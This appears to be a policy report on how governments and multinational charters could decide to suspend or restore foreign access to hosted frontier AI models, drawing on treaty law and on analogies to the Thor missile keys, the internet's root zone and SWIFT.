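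The declaration, reproduced in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), recognises in its preamble the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", alongside innovation and diversified supply chains. This is the closest the text comes to a promise about hosted models. After the preamble, it defines what the ten participants want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" include software and knowledge whose theft, unauthorised transfer or misuse could harm the participants, which is broad enough to cover a frontier model's weights. "Critical infrastructure" includes digital systems that underpin AI supply chains and whose disruption would cause significant harm.

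An Emirati official might argue that switching off a model on the Abu Dhabi campus is such a disruption. The preamble also mentions "economic coercion", which could describe an American threat to cut off an ally. But the declaration is mainly about hostile outsiders, and it has no procedure for one participant to complain about another.

| Question | Five Eyes statement | San Francisco Declaration |
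|---|---|---|
| Who may start a cut-off? | Not addressed, so national law decides | Not addressed; participants refer to their "respective policies" |
| Who must agree? | No ally | No ally |
| Whom does it cover, and who is exempt? | General promise of "timely access"; no exemption | General support for access; no exemption |
| How much notice? | None promised | None promised |
| Who can appeal? | Nobody under the statement | Nobody under the declaration |
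| Who restores access? | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Neither text gives allies a veto or a right to be consulted. The participants in San Francisco resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, including one on "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs" and another on AI security and resilience. Allies could use either group to negotiate notice of a suspension, but the published descriptions do not mention this, and the meaning of "safe harbors" is unclear.

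The declaration might help allies indirectly, because it reaffirms cooperation on enforcing each country's rules against "undue access" to sensitive technologies. If Japan could show that it reliably kept out the foreign military-intelligence users named in Lutnick's letter, the United States would have less reason to include Japanese customers in the next order. But Washington has not promised this benefit in return for Japan's enforcement work. China's foreign ministry has already criticised the declaration, saying that China opposes closed and exclusive groupings in AI.

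### Britain's plan for the G20

At a summit in Miami in December, Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the members to agree on an AI safety "pact" by the time he hosts them in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos, a Greek news site, relays a Politico report on the plan.

Burnham has presented four principles to Parliament: human control of AI, openness about discoveries in the laboratories, independent verification of how developers manage risk, and making the most of the technology's benefits. He and his team were still working on them the weekend before. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs a cross-party parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed a lot of work. An MP from Burnham's party complained that the Chinese and US governments had no idea what Britain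 wanted from the G20.

Some in the British government imagine starting with technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would follow, though the United States, China or both would probably resist it. One senior figure called the approach almost a coalition of the willing, which suggests that Britain might go ahead without some G20 members. That could work for testing standards, since even a few countries can agree to recognise each other's results. But a pact on access without the United States would exclude the country where most of the models used by its members are based.

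None of the four principles limits cutting off access to a model. The principles of human control and independent verification could even strengthen the case for a suspension if a developer failed an inspection. A state that depends on the model would have to rely on the fourth principle and argue that nobody can benefit from a model that can be withdrawn without warning.

British officials plan to raise the principles privately in Miami, where they expect no separate session on technology. Detailed negotiation would begin with the leaders' representatives in December or January and continue in March. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. Kenya is not a G20 member, so if it wants a clause on notice for hospitals like the one in Nairobi, it will have to seek it through the African Union, which is a member.

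## Proposed charters and their rules on suspension and exit

The allied statements of 2026 left each government free to cut off a model alone, but researchers have drafted plans for governments to control frontier AI jointly. Three are detailed enough to examine: a shared developer for middle-sized countries, a ban on superintelligence led by the United States and China, and a five-year limit on training. None is in force, and none includes a procedure for suspending a hosted model.

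### A shared developer for middle-sized countries

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is a memo hosted on the website of Oxford University's AI governance initiative. It addresses "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and computers but cannot stay at the frontier alone. Abecassis and colleagues want to spare these countries the choice between depending on American or Chinese models and doing without them. They project that the leading training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster more than $20 billion, costs that several countries could share, though they warn that such figures are unreliable.

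The founding members would choose how to govern the partnership. The proposal recommends that they avoid long consensus procedures and let an appointed leadership run operations under the member states' oversight. It mentions CERN, the European physics laboratory, as one possible model. It doesn't include a voting rule or discuss what happens to a member that leaves or breaks the rules. Members could contribute money, computers, data or staff, and their access would grow with their contribution. If Kenya contributed less than France, it would therefore start with less access, without any vote to reduce it.

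A footnote leaves open who would hold the weights. The partnership might license its models, have a central body run them for the members, publish them, or combine these options. This choice could affect cut-offs more than any voting rule would. A central body that runs the model can refuse a member's requests. If each member has its own copy under a licence, the partnership can revoke the licence but may be unable to disable the copy. Once the partnership publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw them. The authors assume licensing for illustration, but a licence could provide a copy of the weights or only an account.

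Abecassis and colleagues list a full cut-off among the dangers of relying on foreign models, and they want the partnership to minimise its use of computers that are foreign-owned or in non-member states. They suggest no rule for a member that hosts the shared model, which could cut off the other members just as easily.

### A ban run by Washington and Beijing

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty of 15 articles to stop anyone from building it too soon. (David Abecassis of MIRI is not the Adrien Abecassis who co-wrote the Oxford memo.)

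The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly fewer than the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed, and require approval for those above 10²². Models from before the treaty could stay in use, but nobody could retrain them with more than 10²³ further operations. The Nairobi hospital could keep its model but might wait decades for a much better one.

An Executive Council governs the treaty, and its first members are the United States and China. It takes new decisions only by consensus, and either member can veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. Other countries may join the treaty, but they get no vote unless the Council admits them as Council members, and the Council can amend the treaty without their consent. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can tighten some limits immediately, but those changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council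 approves them.

Developers keep their weights. The technical body can demand copies of models from monitored training runs for testing, but other states get access only if the owner agrees.

A state that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The draft does not exclude an accused member from the Council's vote, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The other country could still act, because any party with credible evidence may take protective action, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards.

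A state can leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, a formula from older arms treaties. Before leaving, it must hand over or permanently disable every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. France would therefore lose its AI data centres if it left. This also weakens France's position while it stays in, because the Council would know how much France would lose by carrying out a threat to leave.

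The treaty could still interrupt a hosted model through its controls on chips. If the technical body cannot tell whether chips are doing forbidden work, their operator must switch them off. The Council might also get the means to disable them remotely. Either Council member could veto the technical body's decision, but the host state could only open a dispute, and users would have no right to be notified. The developer might keep serving users from another data centre.

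In their notes on the draft treaty's article about chip production, Scher and colleagues consider barring non-members from using models through APIs, but they leave this out of the text. They concentrate on training because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem dangerous to run, though they accept that a model whose use could cause catastrophic harm would need controls on use as well. In June 2026, Lutnick cut off access to two finished models because of what users might do with them. The draft has no procedure for such a case.

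### A limit that expires

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) adopts a similar limit on training in a hypothetical five-year agreement between China and the members of NATO. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. These conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

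Finke does not say what happens if they cannot agree on that either. The agreement would presumably expire, so one state could end the limit by refusing to extend it. As a variation, Finke suggests naming a smaller group of states whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase.

A state could leave on four months' notice in response to extraordinary events. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and Finke thinks members should be free to respond before such a centre opens. Without such a rival, Finke would not include a right to leave.

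The paper does not discuss who holds the weights, and Finke expects the use of existing systems to remain unrestricted. Finke also assumes that members cannot switch off each other's AI, so a state that broke the limit would mainly damage its reputation.

### When the charter is silent

Suppose Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Kenya set up a shared developer by treaty, incorporate it in Canada and host its model in France. The hospital in Nairobi uses that model. If the founders follow the Oxford memo and write nothing about leaving, general treaty law governs withdrawal.

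Most of that law is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law. Under Article 54, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars a state from withdrawing on its own unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state that relies on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

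Founders who leave out an exit clause may therefore lock themselves in, or start a long argument about what they intended. They could also argue about whether circumstances have changed, because Article 62 lets a state leave after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. This applies only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the state's consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke finds it hard to predict what would meet this test for an AI treaty, but thinks one likely case is an outside state gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

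Article 60 allows the other parties to suspend a treaty after one party commits a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Suspension here means that states stop performing their obligations towards each other, and does not refer to access to a model.

If France cut off Kenya's access in violation of the charter, that would probably be a material breach, since access was the reason for founding the developer. Canada, Germany, Japan and Kenya could then suspend or end the treaty with France, but only if all four agreed. As the party especially affected, Kenya could act alone to suspend the treaty between itself and France. It would normally have to notify the other parties first and give them three months to object. Suspension might let Kenya stop paying its share of the French data centre, but it would not restore the hospital's access to the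 model.

### Leaving the treaty and keeping the model

Kenya's right to withdraw determines when its treaty obligations end. Whether the hospital can keep using the model depends on who holds the weights and what the developer is willing to sell.

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty and the remaining parties are released from future obligations to each other. Rights the state has already acquired survive unless the treaty provides otherwise. If the hospital uses the hosted model, the other four no longer have to serve it, although the developer may accept it as an ordinary foreign customer. If Kenya has a copy of the weights, the copy will keep working. The charter might require Kenya to delete it, but the others would find it hard to check whether Kenya had done so.

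If one of the more powerful members left, it could affect the hospital more than if Kenya did. France would still have the machines on its territory, though it might not have the keys to decrypt the weights. Canada's government could still give orders to a company incorporated there. Either country's departure could end the hospital's access even while Kenya remained a member in good standing.

Under the MIRI draft treaty, a state that leaves must give up its large chip clusters, but the treaty does not stop non-members from using computers in member states over a network. If France left, it could lose its data centres while French hospitals kept their accounts with a foreign supplier, unless the remaining members chose to cut off that access.

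A longer notice period would help dependent members if the host left. Under Finke's four-month notice period, they would have to find or build new capacity about as fast as anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke gives 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a site that draws a gigawatt, so a year's notice would be more realistic. But neither period would protect the hospital unless the charter also required France to keep the service running until its withdrawal took effect.

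### Five states and one model

The charter could instead require a vote before anyone cuts off access. If at least *q* of *n* members must vote for a cut-off, *n* − *q* + 1 members can block it.

| Rule | Who can force a cut-off | Who can block one | Combinations that end access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Any 3 | Any 3 | 16 of 32 |
| Four-fifths majority | Any 4 | Any 2 | 6 of 32 |
| Unanimity | All 5 | Any 1 | 1 of 32 |
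| Simple majority with a host-state veto | France and any 2 others | France alone, or any 3 others | 11 of 32 |

Kenya needs two allies to save the hospital's access under a simple majority, one under the four-fifths rule and none under unanimity. The French veto helps Kenya only if France also wants to keep that access.

That veto also shifts power from the other members to France. Under a simple majority, each state's vote changes the outcome in 6 of the 16 ways the other four can vote. With the veto, France's vote changes the outcome in 11 of the 16, and every other state's in only 3. Canada, whose law binds the developer, has no more say than Germany. A charter could also give Canada a veto. A cut-off would then be a co-signed exit between the home state and the host state, but Kenya would depend on two governments instead of one.

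MIRI's Executive Council starts with two members, who must both agree to force a decision. Either can block one, but the other parties can neither force nor block a decision. If the Council grew to five members and still required consensus, it would fit the third row of the table.

Requiring unanimity protects dependent states best, but it lets a single government keep a dangerous model running, perhaps because its companies profit from it. Four-fifths looks like a better compromise for a group this small. But members may need days to vote, and a model can do harm within hours. The founders could borrow the thirty-day rule that Scher and colleagues wrote for emergency changes to training limits. The head of the shared developer could suspend the model at once, and access would return automatically after thirty days unless four members voted to extend the suspension. The hospital could still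 lose access for longer than Fable 5 was offline in June, so the founders might prefer ten days.

The automatic return is important because a high voting threshold can make access easier to end when the vote is on whether to keep it. If the five states grant each other access for five years at a time and can renew it only by unanimous agreement, as Finke's parties would extend their limit, any one of them can end everyone's access by refusing to renew. If restoring a suspended model takes four votes, two states can keep it switched off.

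### If the host ignores the vote

France controls the building and its electricity, and Canada can give orders to the developer. Either can end the service without a vote, so in practice one state can force a cut-off under any rule in the table. France might also refuse to carry out a cut-off that the others have voted for, and most of the available solutions address only this second problem.

Abecassis and colleagues rely on politics to discourage withholding. They argue that a single state has few internal reasons to share its technology, whereas members with different interests make "blanket withholding harder to sustain". This is plausible if France cuts off all four partners, since it would anger them all at once. It is much less reassuring for Kenya if France cuts off only Kenya and the other three are willing to accept that.

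Finke argues that reputation should restrain France as long as it wants the other members as partners and customers. Finke notes that reputation matters most if states with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, but considers this uncertain. Finke also mentions a more favourable arrangement, in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, but does not rely on it.

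Scher and colleagues describe several such arrangements in their notes on withdrawal, though their draft includes none of them. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters. Makers could build new chips with locks that need regular approval from several states. The parties could also put important infrastructure in a third country, which could seize or destroy it if a party left the treaty. Scher and colleagues write that such methods need only "a little technological investment", but elsewhere they cite an estimate of two to five years for chips that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state. Less secure versions might be ready within months.

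All three methods make it easier to stop a model. A kill switch would let Canada enforce a vote that France ignored, but it would also let Canada stop the model without a vote. Chip locks can be fairer if the founders choose the number of approvals carefully. If all five states must approve before the chips continue, any one of them can stop the model by doing nothing. If two approvals are enough, the model stops only when four states refuse, so the hardware enforces the four-fifths rule. France alone could then neither stop the chips nor keep them running after the other four had withdrawn their approval.

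But no lock can stop France from cutting off the electricity. Moving the machines to a third country would let that country do the same, although it may have less reason to. MIRI's protective actions don't help either, since bombing a data centre would not restore a hospital's access to its model.

To keep the service running against the host's wishes, the members would need copies of the weights and enough chips in at least two states. The Oxford memo proposes a few core facilities in different countries, mainly for research and training, and lets the founders decide where the finished models run. If Japan also hosted the model and France cut off access, the hospital would still have service, but it would get slower responses or wait longer in a queue. Canada could still order the developer to stop both sites, unless Japan held the decryption keys and had staff who could run the model without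 the developer. But Japan could then also keep the model running after the other four members had voted to withdraw it.

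## Decisions that need two signatures: Thor missiles and the internet's root zone

As of December 2026, no government or developer appears to have published an arrangement that requires two parties to sign before a foreign user loses access to a hosted frontier model. The closest is President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, which requires approval before a supplier disables a security agency's AI system, but it protects only the American government.

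Most proposals since June have been about improving a single decider's judgement. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns American developers that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend their main products with little notice. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of frontier models and has emergency remedies milder than a shutdown. Rasser also wants a path to mutual recognition with allies, which would presumably let an ally rely on the agency's findings. But under this plan Washington would still not need an ally's approval to cut off access.

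Britain and the United States both had to approve any launch of the Thor nuclear missiles, and until 2016 a private organisation and the US government both had to approve changes to the internet's master list of domains. These older systems are only analogies for withdrawing a model, partly because a missile launch is irreversible, while access to a suspended model can resume the next day.

### Two keys for one missile

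Thor had a range of about 1,500 nautical miles, too short to reach the Soviet Union from America. The United States therefore supplied 60 of the missiles to the Royal Air Force (RAF), which kept them at 20 sites in eastern and central England. The first arrived in 1958, and the last squadrons disbanded in August 1963.

The UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958) set the terms for the Thor missiles. Britain owned the missiles, provided the sites and supplied the crews. The nuclear warheads remained in "full United States ownership, custody and control", as American law required. Paragraph 7 made launching the missiles "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments". Duncan Sandys, the defence minister, told Parliament that this meant a positive decision by both governments, not by their military commanders (Hansard, 1958).

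Each launch crew worked with an American authentication officer. *Thor in the United Kingdom*, an account by the Harrington Museum, which is near one of the sites, describes the two-key launch procedure. A British officer turned his key to start an automatic five-phase countdown, in which the equipment checked the guidance system, pulled back the missile's shelter, raised the missile and loaded its fuel. In the fourth phase, the American turned his own key from "Peace" to "War", which armed the warhead. Only then could the countdown continue to the last phase, when the engines started.

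The British crew could therefore take the missile to within about three minutes of lift-off, but no further, without the American key. The American officer could not begin the launch sequence without the crew. Their orders also came separately, the prime minister's through the RAF's Bomber Command and the president's through a US Air Force headquarters in the same town. A forged or mistaken order from one government would not have been enough to launch the missile.

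The two leaders still needed a way to reach a joint decision. The US and UK governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958), known as the Murphy–Dean agreement after the officials who signed it, said the leaders would speak to each other personally. Jones (2024) writes in *A matter of joint decision* that later presidents and prime ministers updated and reaffirmed the agreement. The leaders might not have had time for that conversation in the few minutes before Soviet missiles landed. The officials were aware of this problem and insisted in their report on "minimum delay".

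Speed also influenced the design of the keys. The Americans could have protected their control of the warheads by storing them all at one airbase, but getting the missiles ready might then have taken 57 hours. With the warheads in place and an American key beside each launch crew, it took about 15 minutes.

### What each side could do alone

According to Hansard, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told Parliament in 1957 that the Americans would have "a negative control" through the warheads, meaning they could prevent a launch but not order one. One MP said it was humiliating that an ally would trust Britain with a weapon but not with the ammunition. Macmillan answered that Britain remained free to make its own warheads. But Britain had no plans to make any for Thor, so it could not have fired a nuclear-armed Thor without American consent.

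Britain had weaker protection against the American bombers already on its soil. Macmillan described them as American machines with American crews and bombs, under Washington's sole control, although Washington had agreed not to use them without British consent. Britain could refuse consent but had no key to enforce its refusal. In 1983, when the United States was about to bring cruise missiles to Britain, a member of the House of Lords asked what a British "finger on the safety catch" would cost. The minister replied that Britain had owned and manned Thor, and then discussed what it would cost Britain to provide 160 cruise missiles of its own (Hansard, 1983). He evidently thought that Britain should buy the missiles if it wanted a key.

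Britain and the United States had to decide jointly to launch Thor, but either government could end the agreement after five years by giving six months' notice. All the spare parts came from the United States. In May 1962 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Britain that American support would stop after October 1964. Britain could not veto this decision, and it retired the missiles a year before the deadline.

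A developer could get around a requirement for two signatures to withdraw access in the same way. Suppose an agreement barred Anthropic from cutting off a Kenyan hospital without Kenya's signature. Anthropic could keep to the agreement but stop updating the model, which would eventually give the hospital good reason to leave.

The Thor keys worked because each government physically held something the other needed to launch. They were also designed to prevent a launch, and a missile stays on the ground if nobody acts. A hosted model stops if nobody pays for electricity or replaces failed chips. An agreement that protects access therefore has to keep the model running even when one partner wants it off, which is much harder to achieve with two keys.

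### The master list of domains

The root zone is a file that lists every top-level domain, such as .com or Kenya's .ke, and the servers that hold the addresses under each one. A computer looking up a .ke website may have to start there. If someone deleted .ke from the file, the machines hosting those websites would keep running, but most people could no longer find the sites by name.

Before October 2016, a change to the root zone file passed through three organisations. If Kenya's domain manager wanted to move to new servers, it sent a request to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian nonprofit. ICANN checked that the request was genuine and that the new servers worked, then passed the request to an agency of the US Commerce Department. The agency confirmed that ICANN had followed its procedures and authorised the change. Verisign, the American company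 that also runs .com, edited the file and sent it to the operators of the internet's root servers.

ICANN could not change the root zone file without the US government's approval, and the government normally waited for a request from ICANN. Changes therefore normally needed two signatures in effect, but the two parties were not equal, because ICANN did this work under a contract with the Commerce Department. A 1998 amendment to Verisign's separate agreement with the department required the company to get written direction from the government before changing the file. If officials had told Verisign to delete a country's domain without a request from ICANN, they would have broken the established procedure, but ICANN had no technical means of stopping them.

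The US government treated its approval of root zone changes mostly as a check on paperwork, though it also had informal influence. In 2005 the Commerce Department asked ICANN to take more time over .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography, and ICANN's board later rejected the proposal. The board approved the domain in 2011. The US government disagreed with that decision but let the domain into the root zone.

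### Why the American signature ended

American officials had said since 1998 that their role was temporary. Other governments disliked one state having a special position over a system that everyone used, especially after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up the role if the internet's users, companies and engineers could agree on a replacement that was not run by governments.

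ICANN submitted a plan two years later. Some Republicans in Congress opposed it, arguing that it would give authoritarian governments more influence over the internet, and four American states sued to stop it. A federal judge refused to block the change, and the US government's contract with ICANN expired at the end of September 2016. ICANN now sends approved changes directly to Verisign under a contract between the two.

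No other government took over the American signature. Dropping it made sense because the step had mainly confirmed ICANN's own checks, and a second approval that nearly always follows the first adds delay and very little protection. It also removed a formal way for Washington to block a change. But ICANN is still subject to American courts and sanctions law. In 2014, victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran began trying to seize its domain, .ir, through ICANN. The D.C. Circuit ruled against them in August 2016, two months before the contract expired, because of the harm to others who relied on the system, none of whom had a signature in the procedure.

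### Ukraine's request of 2022

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains, permanently or temporarily. He named .ru, its Cyrillic equivalent .рф, and .su, which dates from the Soviet Union. He also asked ICANN to help revoke the security certificates of websites under those domains and to shut down root servers in Russia. He argued that Russia was using the internet for propaganda and cyberattacks.

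ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March. He wrote that ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions and that its mission did not include punishing part of the internet, whatever the provocation. For a national domain, ICANN mostly checks requests from authorised parties in that country, and its policies did not let it disconnect Russia on its own initiative. Other organisations issued the certificates, and independent operators ran the root servers. Marby also said people needed broad access to the internet to get reliable information and a range of views.

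The requirement for American approval had ended more than five years earlier, so it played no part in the refusal. The rule on who may request a change protected .ru, because no authorised party in Russia had requested one. The same rule would have blocked Ukraine in 2015, unless the US government had been willing to ignore the procedure and instruct Verisign directly.

Marby was probably right about the effects. Russia had passed a law in 2019 to build its own domain name system, so its government might have kept Russian sites working at home while people abroad lost them. Both independent Russian websites and the state's propaganda outlets would have lost foreign readers. But the rule would be a poor model for frontier AI. A user running cyberattacks with a hosted model would never sign a request to end its own access, so somebody else has to be able to start a cut-off. Requiring a second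 signature as well makes sense only if it is worth the delay.

### How a second signature changes the errors

Suppose a government would wrongly cut off access to a safe model with probability *a* and wrongly leave a dangerous one online with probability *b*. Suppose also that a second government has the same error rates and that the two judge independently.

If both must sign, a wrongful cut requires both to make the same mistake, which has probability *a*². A necessary cut requires both to judge correctly, which has probability (1 − *b*)², so the chance of missing it is 1 − (1 − *b*)².

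With both error rates at 10 per cent, requiring both signatures reduces wrongful cuts from 10 per cent to 1 per cent but raises missed cuts from 10 per cent to 19 per cent. If either government may cut access alone, wrongful cuts rise to 1 − (1 − *a*)², or 19 per cent, and missed cuts fall to *b*², or 1 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often governments make such mistakes about AI models.

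| Rule | Wrongful cuts, independent judgement | Missed cuts, independent judgement | Wrongful cuts, half of cases shared | Missed cuts, half of cases shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One government decides | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both must sign | 1% | 19% | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Either may cut | 19% | 1% | 14.5% | 5.5% |

Which rule is better depends on how common false alarms are and how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. Suppose 90 of 100 alarms concern safe models and 10 concern dangerous ones. On average, one government acting alone would make 9 wrongful cuts and miss 1 necessary cut. Requiring both signatures would reduce the wrongful cuts to 0.9 and raise the missed cuts to 1.9, preventing about nine wrongful cuts for every additional dangerous model left online.

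Requiring two signatures would therefore be the better rule if a missed cut did less than nine times as much harm as a wrongful one. If it did more, letting either government cut access would be better. The case for two signatures is easy to make for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad legal advice. For a model that could help someone start an epidemic, one missed cut could do more harm than hundreds of interrupted subscriptions.

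The last two columns of the table assume that in half of all cases the governments rely on the same report and always reach the same conclusion, right or wrong, while in the other half they judge independently. Wrongful cuts under the two-signature rule then come to half of 10 per cent plus half of 1 per cent, or 5.5 per cent. If the governments relied on the same report in every case, all three rules would give 10 per cent for both errors, so requiring a second signature would make no difference to either.

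If Britain had needed to sign Lutnick's order in June but had seen only the American summary of Amazon's jailbreak, its signature would have added little. British testers with their own access to Fable 5 would have added much more, though they might still have made some of the same mistakes, since testers in different countries can use similar methods and miss the same flaw.

The calculation also assumes that both governments are equally careful. An ally that signs whatever Washington sends leaves both error rates at 10 per cent. An ally determined to keep its hospitals online might refuse half of all necessary cuts, which would raise the share missed to 55 per cent. The formula also treats wrongful cuts as random errors, but some are deliberate attempts to put pressure on a trading partner. A second signatory with different interests may protect against these much better than the formula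 suggests.

### A suspension that expires after 72 hours

Two parties can keep an emergency power but limit its use by letting one of them act alone for a short time. Suppose the United States and Kenya agreed on such a rule for Kenyan users of American models, including the Nairobi hospital. The United States could suspend access for 72 hours without Kenya's approval, but it would have to send Kenya its evidence at the same time. If Kenya signed, the suspension could continue for another 30 days. If Kenya refused or did not answer, access would return when the 72 hours ended.

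With the same illustrative error rates and independent judgement, a safe model would have a 10 per cent chance of going offline for three days and a 1 per cent chance of staying off longer. Washington would immediately stop 90 per cent of dangerous models. Kenya would agree to keep 81 per cent of all dangerous models offline, and the other 9 per cent would return after three days. Washington would miss the remaining 10 per cent.

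The 72 hours would help mainly if somebody used them to learn something. Kenya could ask a testing institute it trusted to examine the model, which should reduce Kenya's own errors. The developer could try to repair the fault, though Anthropic needed more than two weeks in June to train its new classifier and get the controls lifted.

The Murphy–Dean agreement included a similar division. On warning of an attack, the American commander could send his bombers towards their targets without waiting for the two leaders to talk, but the crews needed further orders to pass a set line. His decision was still reversible at that point, because the bombers would turn back if no order came. Under the 72-hour rule, access would likewise return if nobody acted further.

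Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. A 72-hour suspension would have ended at 5.21 p.m. on Monday, the day Anthropic's staff met officials at the Commerce Department. Unless a second government had signed by then, foreign users would have regained the legal right to use Fable 5 more than two weeks earlier than they did. But most of those 72 hours fell on a weekend. An agreement could count the hours from when the other party receives the evidence, or allow three working days instead, though either change would lengthen the interruption for users.

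Even a three-day suspension could be serious for a hospital that had built its work around one model. The agreement could require the developer to offer an older model during the suspension, unless the alleged danger affected that model too. In June, for instance, Claude Opus 4.8 was still available while Fable 5 was unavailable.

### When the two parties disagree

Which government benefits from a deadlock depends on the default. If access returns automatically, Kenya gets its way by refusing to sign, but if the suspension continues until both governments agree to lift it, the United States gets its way by doing nothing. The United States would be reluctant to accept automatic return for a model it believed could help attack its banks or power grid. It would probably ask for a national security exception, which would cover nearly every order like Lutnick's.

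The parties could name a third person to settle disagreements, but that person would need access to classified evidence and would have to decide within days. Adding more governments would avoid a simple tie, though voting in a larger group brings in alliances and vetoes. More modestly, the parties could restore the model with the disputed functions blocked while talks continued. The Kenyan hospital could then summarise its records again while the model's hacking capabilities stayed unavailable. This would work only if the filters were reliable, which was the subject of the disagreement in June.

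Washington could also let a suspension expire and start another an hour later. Each suspension would comply with the 72-hour limit, but the hospital would have access for only 1 hour in every 73. Even one 72-hour suspension a week would keep the model offline about 43 per cent of the time.

An agreement could forbid a second suspension on the same evidence and limit total suspension time to, say, six days in any 90. Someone would still have to decide whether evidence was new. A slightly different prompt that exploits the same weakness probably should not count as new, but a new way to extract dangerous instructions should. If an emergency came after Washington had used up its six days, Washington would need Kenya's signature before it could suspend access, so Kenya would have to keep an official on call who could sign.

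### One working switch

Kenya's signature would matter only if the developer waited for it, and in June no foreign government had the technical means to make Anthropic wait. The automatic return has the same weakness, because somebody at the developer has to restore the service when the 72 hours end.

British officers held the key that started the countdown for Thor missiles, so the United States could not launch them alone. Kenya has no comparable control over an American model, because the United States needs nothing from Kenya to stop it.

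Engineers could build a system that gave Kenya a real share of control. They would put an encrypted copy of the model on machines that the American developer did not operate and give each government a key. Either key could start the model, so it would stop for good only if both governments withheld theirs. To allow the 72-hour suspension, the machines could pause on an American signal and restart on a timer. The Kenyan operator would need enough chips, its own electricity and engineers who could run the model without help. The developer would have to accept a working copy of its most valuable product outside its control, and the US government would have to license the export.

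Few developers would agree to that for a hospital in Nairobi, but a financial guarantee would be easier to negotiate. The developer could deposit money with a bank in a third country, and the bank would pay Kenyan customers if access did not return on time. The hospital could spend its share on another model while the governments argued.

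## Cut-offs decided by a group: SWIFT, the nuclear fuel bank and satellite navigation

All 27 EU governments must agree before the European Union can cut a foreign bank off from SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. They have done so against Iranian and Russian banks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does the reverse and protects countries against cut-offs, by keeping a store of uranium in Kazakhstan for those that can no longer buy reactor fuel elsewhere. In satellite navigation, Europe depended on an American signal that the US government could degrade, so it built its own system.

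### How an EU decision binds SWIFT

SWIFT is a cooperative under Belgian law that carries messages between more than 11,000 institutions. About 2,400 of them own it and elect its board. When a bank in Nairobi pays one in Frankfurt, SWIFT delivers the instruction, and the banks settle the payment through accounts they hold with each other. A bank that loses access to SWIFT keeps its accounts but has to reach other banks by slower and less trusted means.

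SWIFT calls itself neutral and says that only governments and legislators can decide on sanctions. As a Belgian company, it has to follow EU sanctions. Central banks from many countries oversee it, and it lists the Bank of Russia as a member of a wider oversight forum. But the overseers deal mainly with security and resilience, and members of the forum don't get a vote on who is cut off.

The EU needs two legal acts to cut off a bank, according to the Council of the EU's *How the EU adopts and reviews sanctions*. The EU's foreign policy chief, the High Representative, proposes a decision, which the Council (ministers from every member state) must adopt unanimously. The High Representative and the European Commission then propose a regulation, which binds companies directly. The guide says ministers adopt both acts unanimously, but Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European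 Union requires only a qualified majority for the regulation, which is at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

The majority rule changes little in practice. In Verfassungsblog's *EU Sanctions and the Mirage of Unanimity* (2025), Johannes Schäffer explains that ministers write nearly all the details into the unanimous decision, copy them into the act that needs only a majority, and adopt both in the same session. One government can therefore block the whole measure by voting against it, but not by abstaining. Schäffer wants the unanimous decision to set only the aims and criteria. A majority could then choose the banks, and a government that had accepted the policy could no longer veto the listing of a particular bank.

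Hungary and Slovakia held up the EU's 20th package of sanctions against Russia for months before standing aside in April 2026, as IntelliNews' *EU’s 20th Russia sanction package introduces full crypto ban* (2026) reported. Schäffer says Hungary has used such vetoes to bargain over unrelated matters, including frozen EU funds. While it lasts, a veto of this kind protects the targeted bank as well as one based on a careful review of whether the cut-off is justified.

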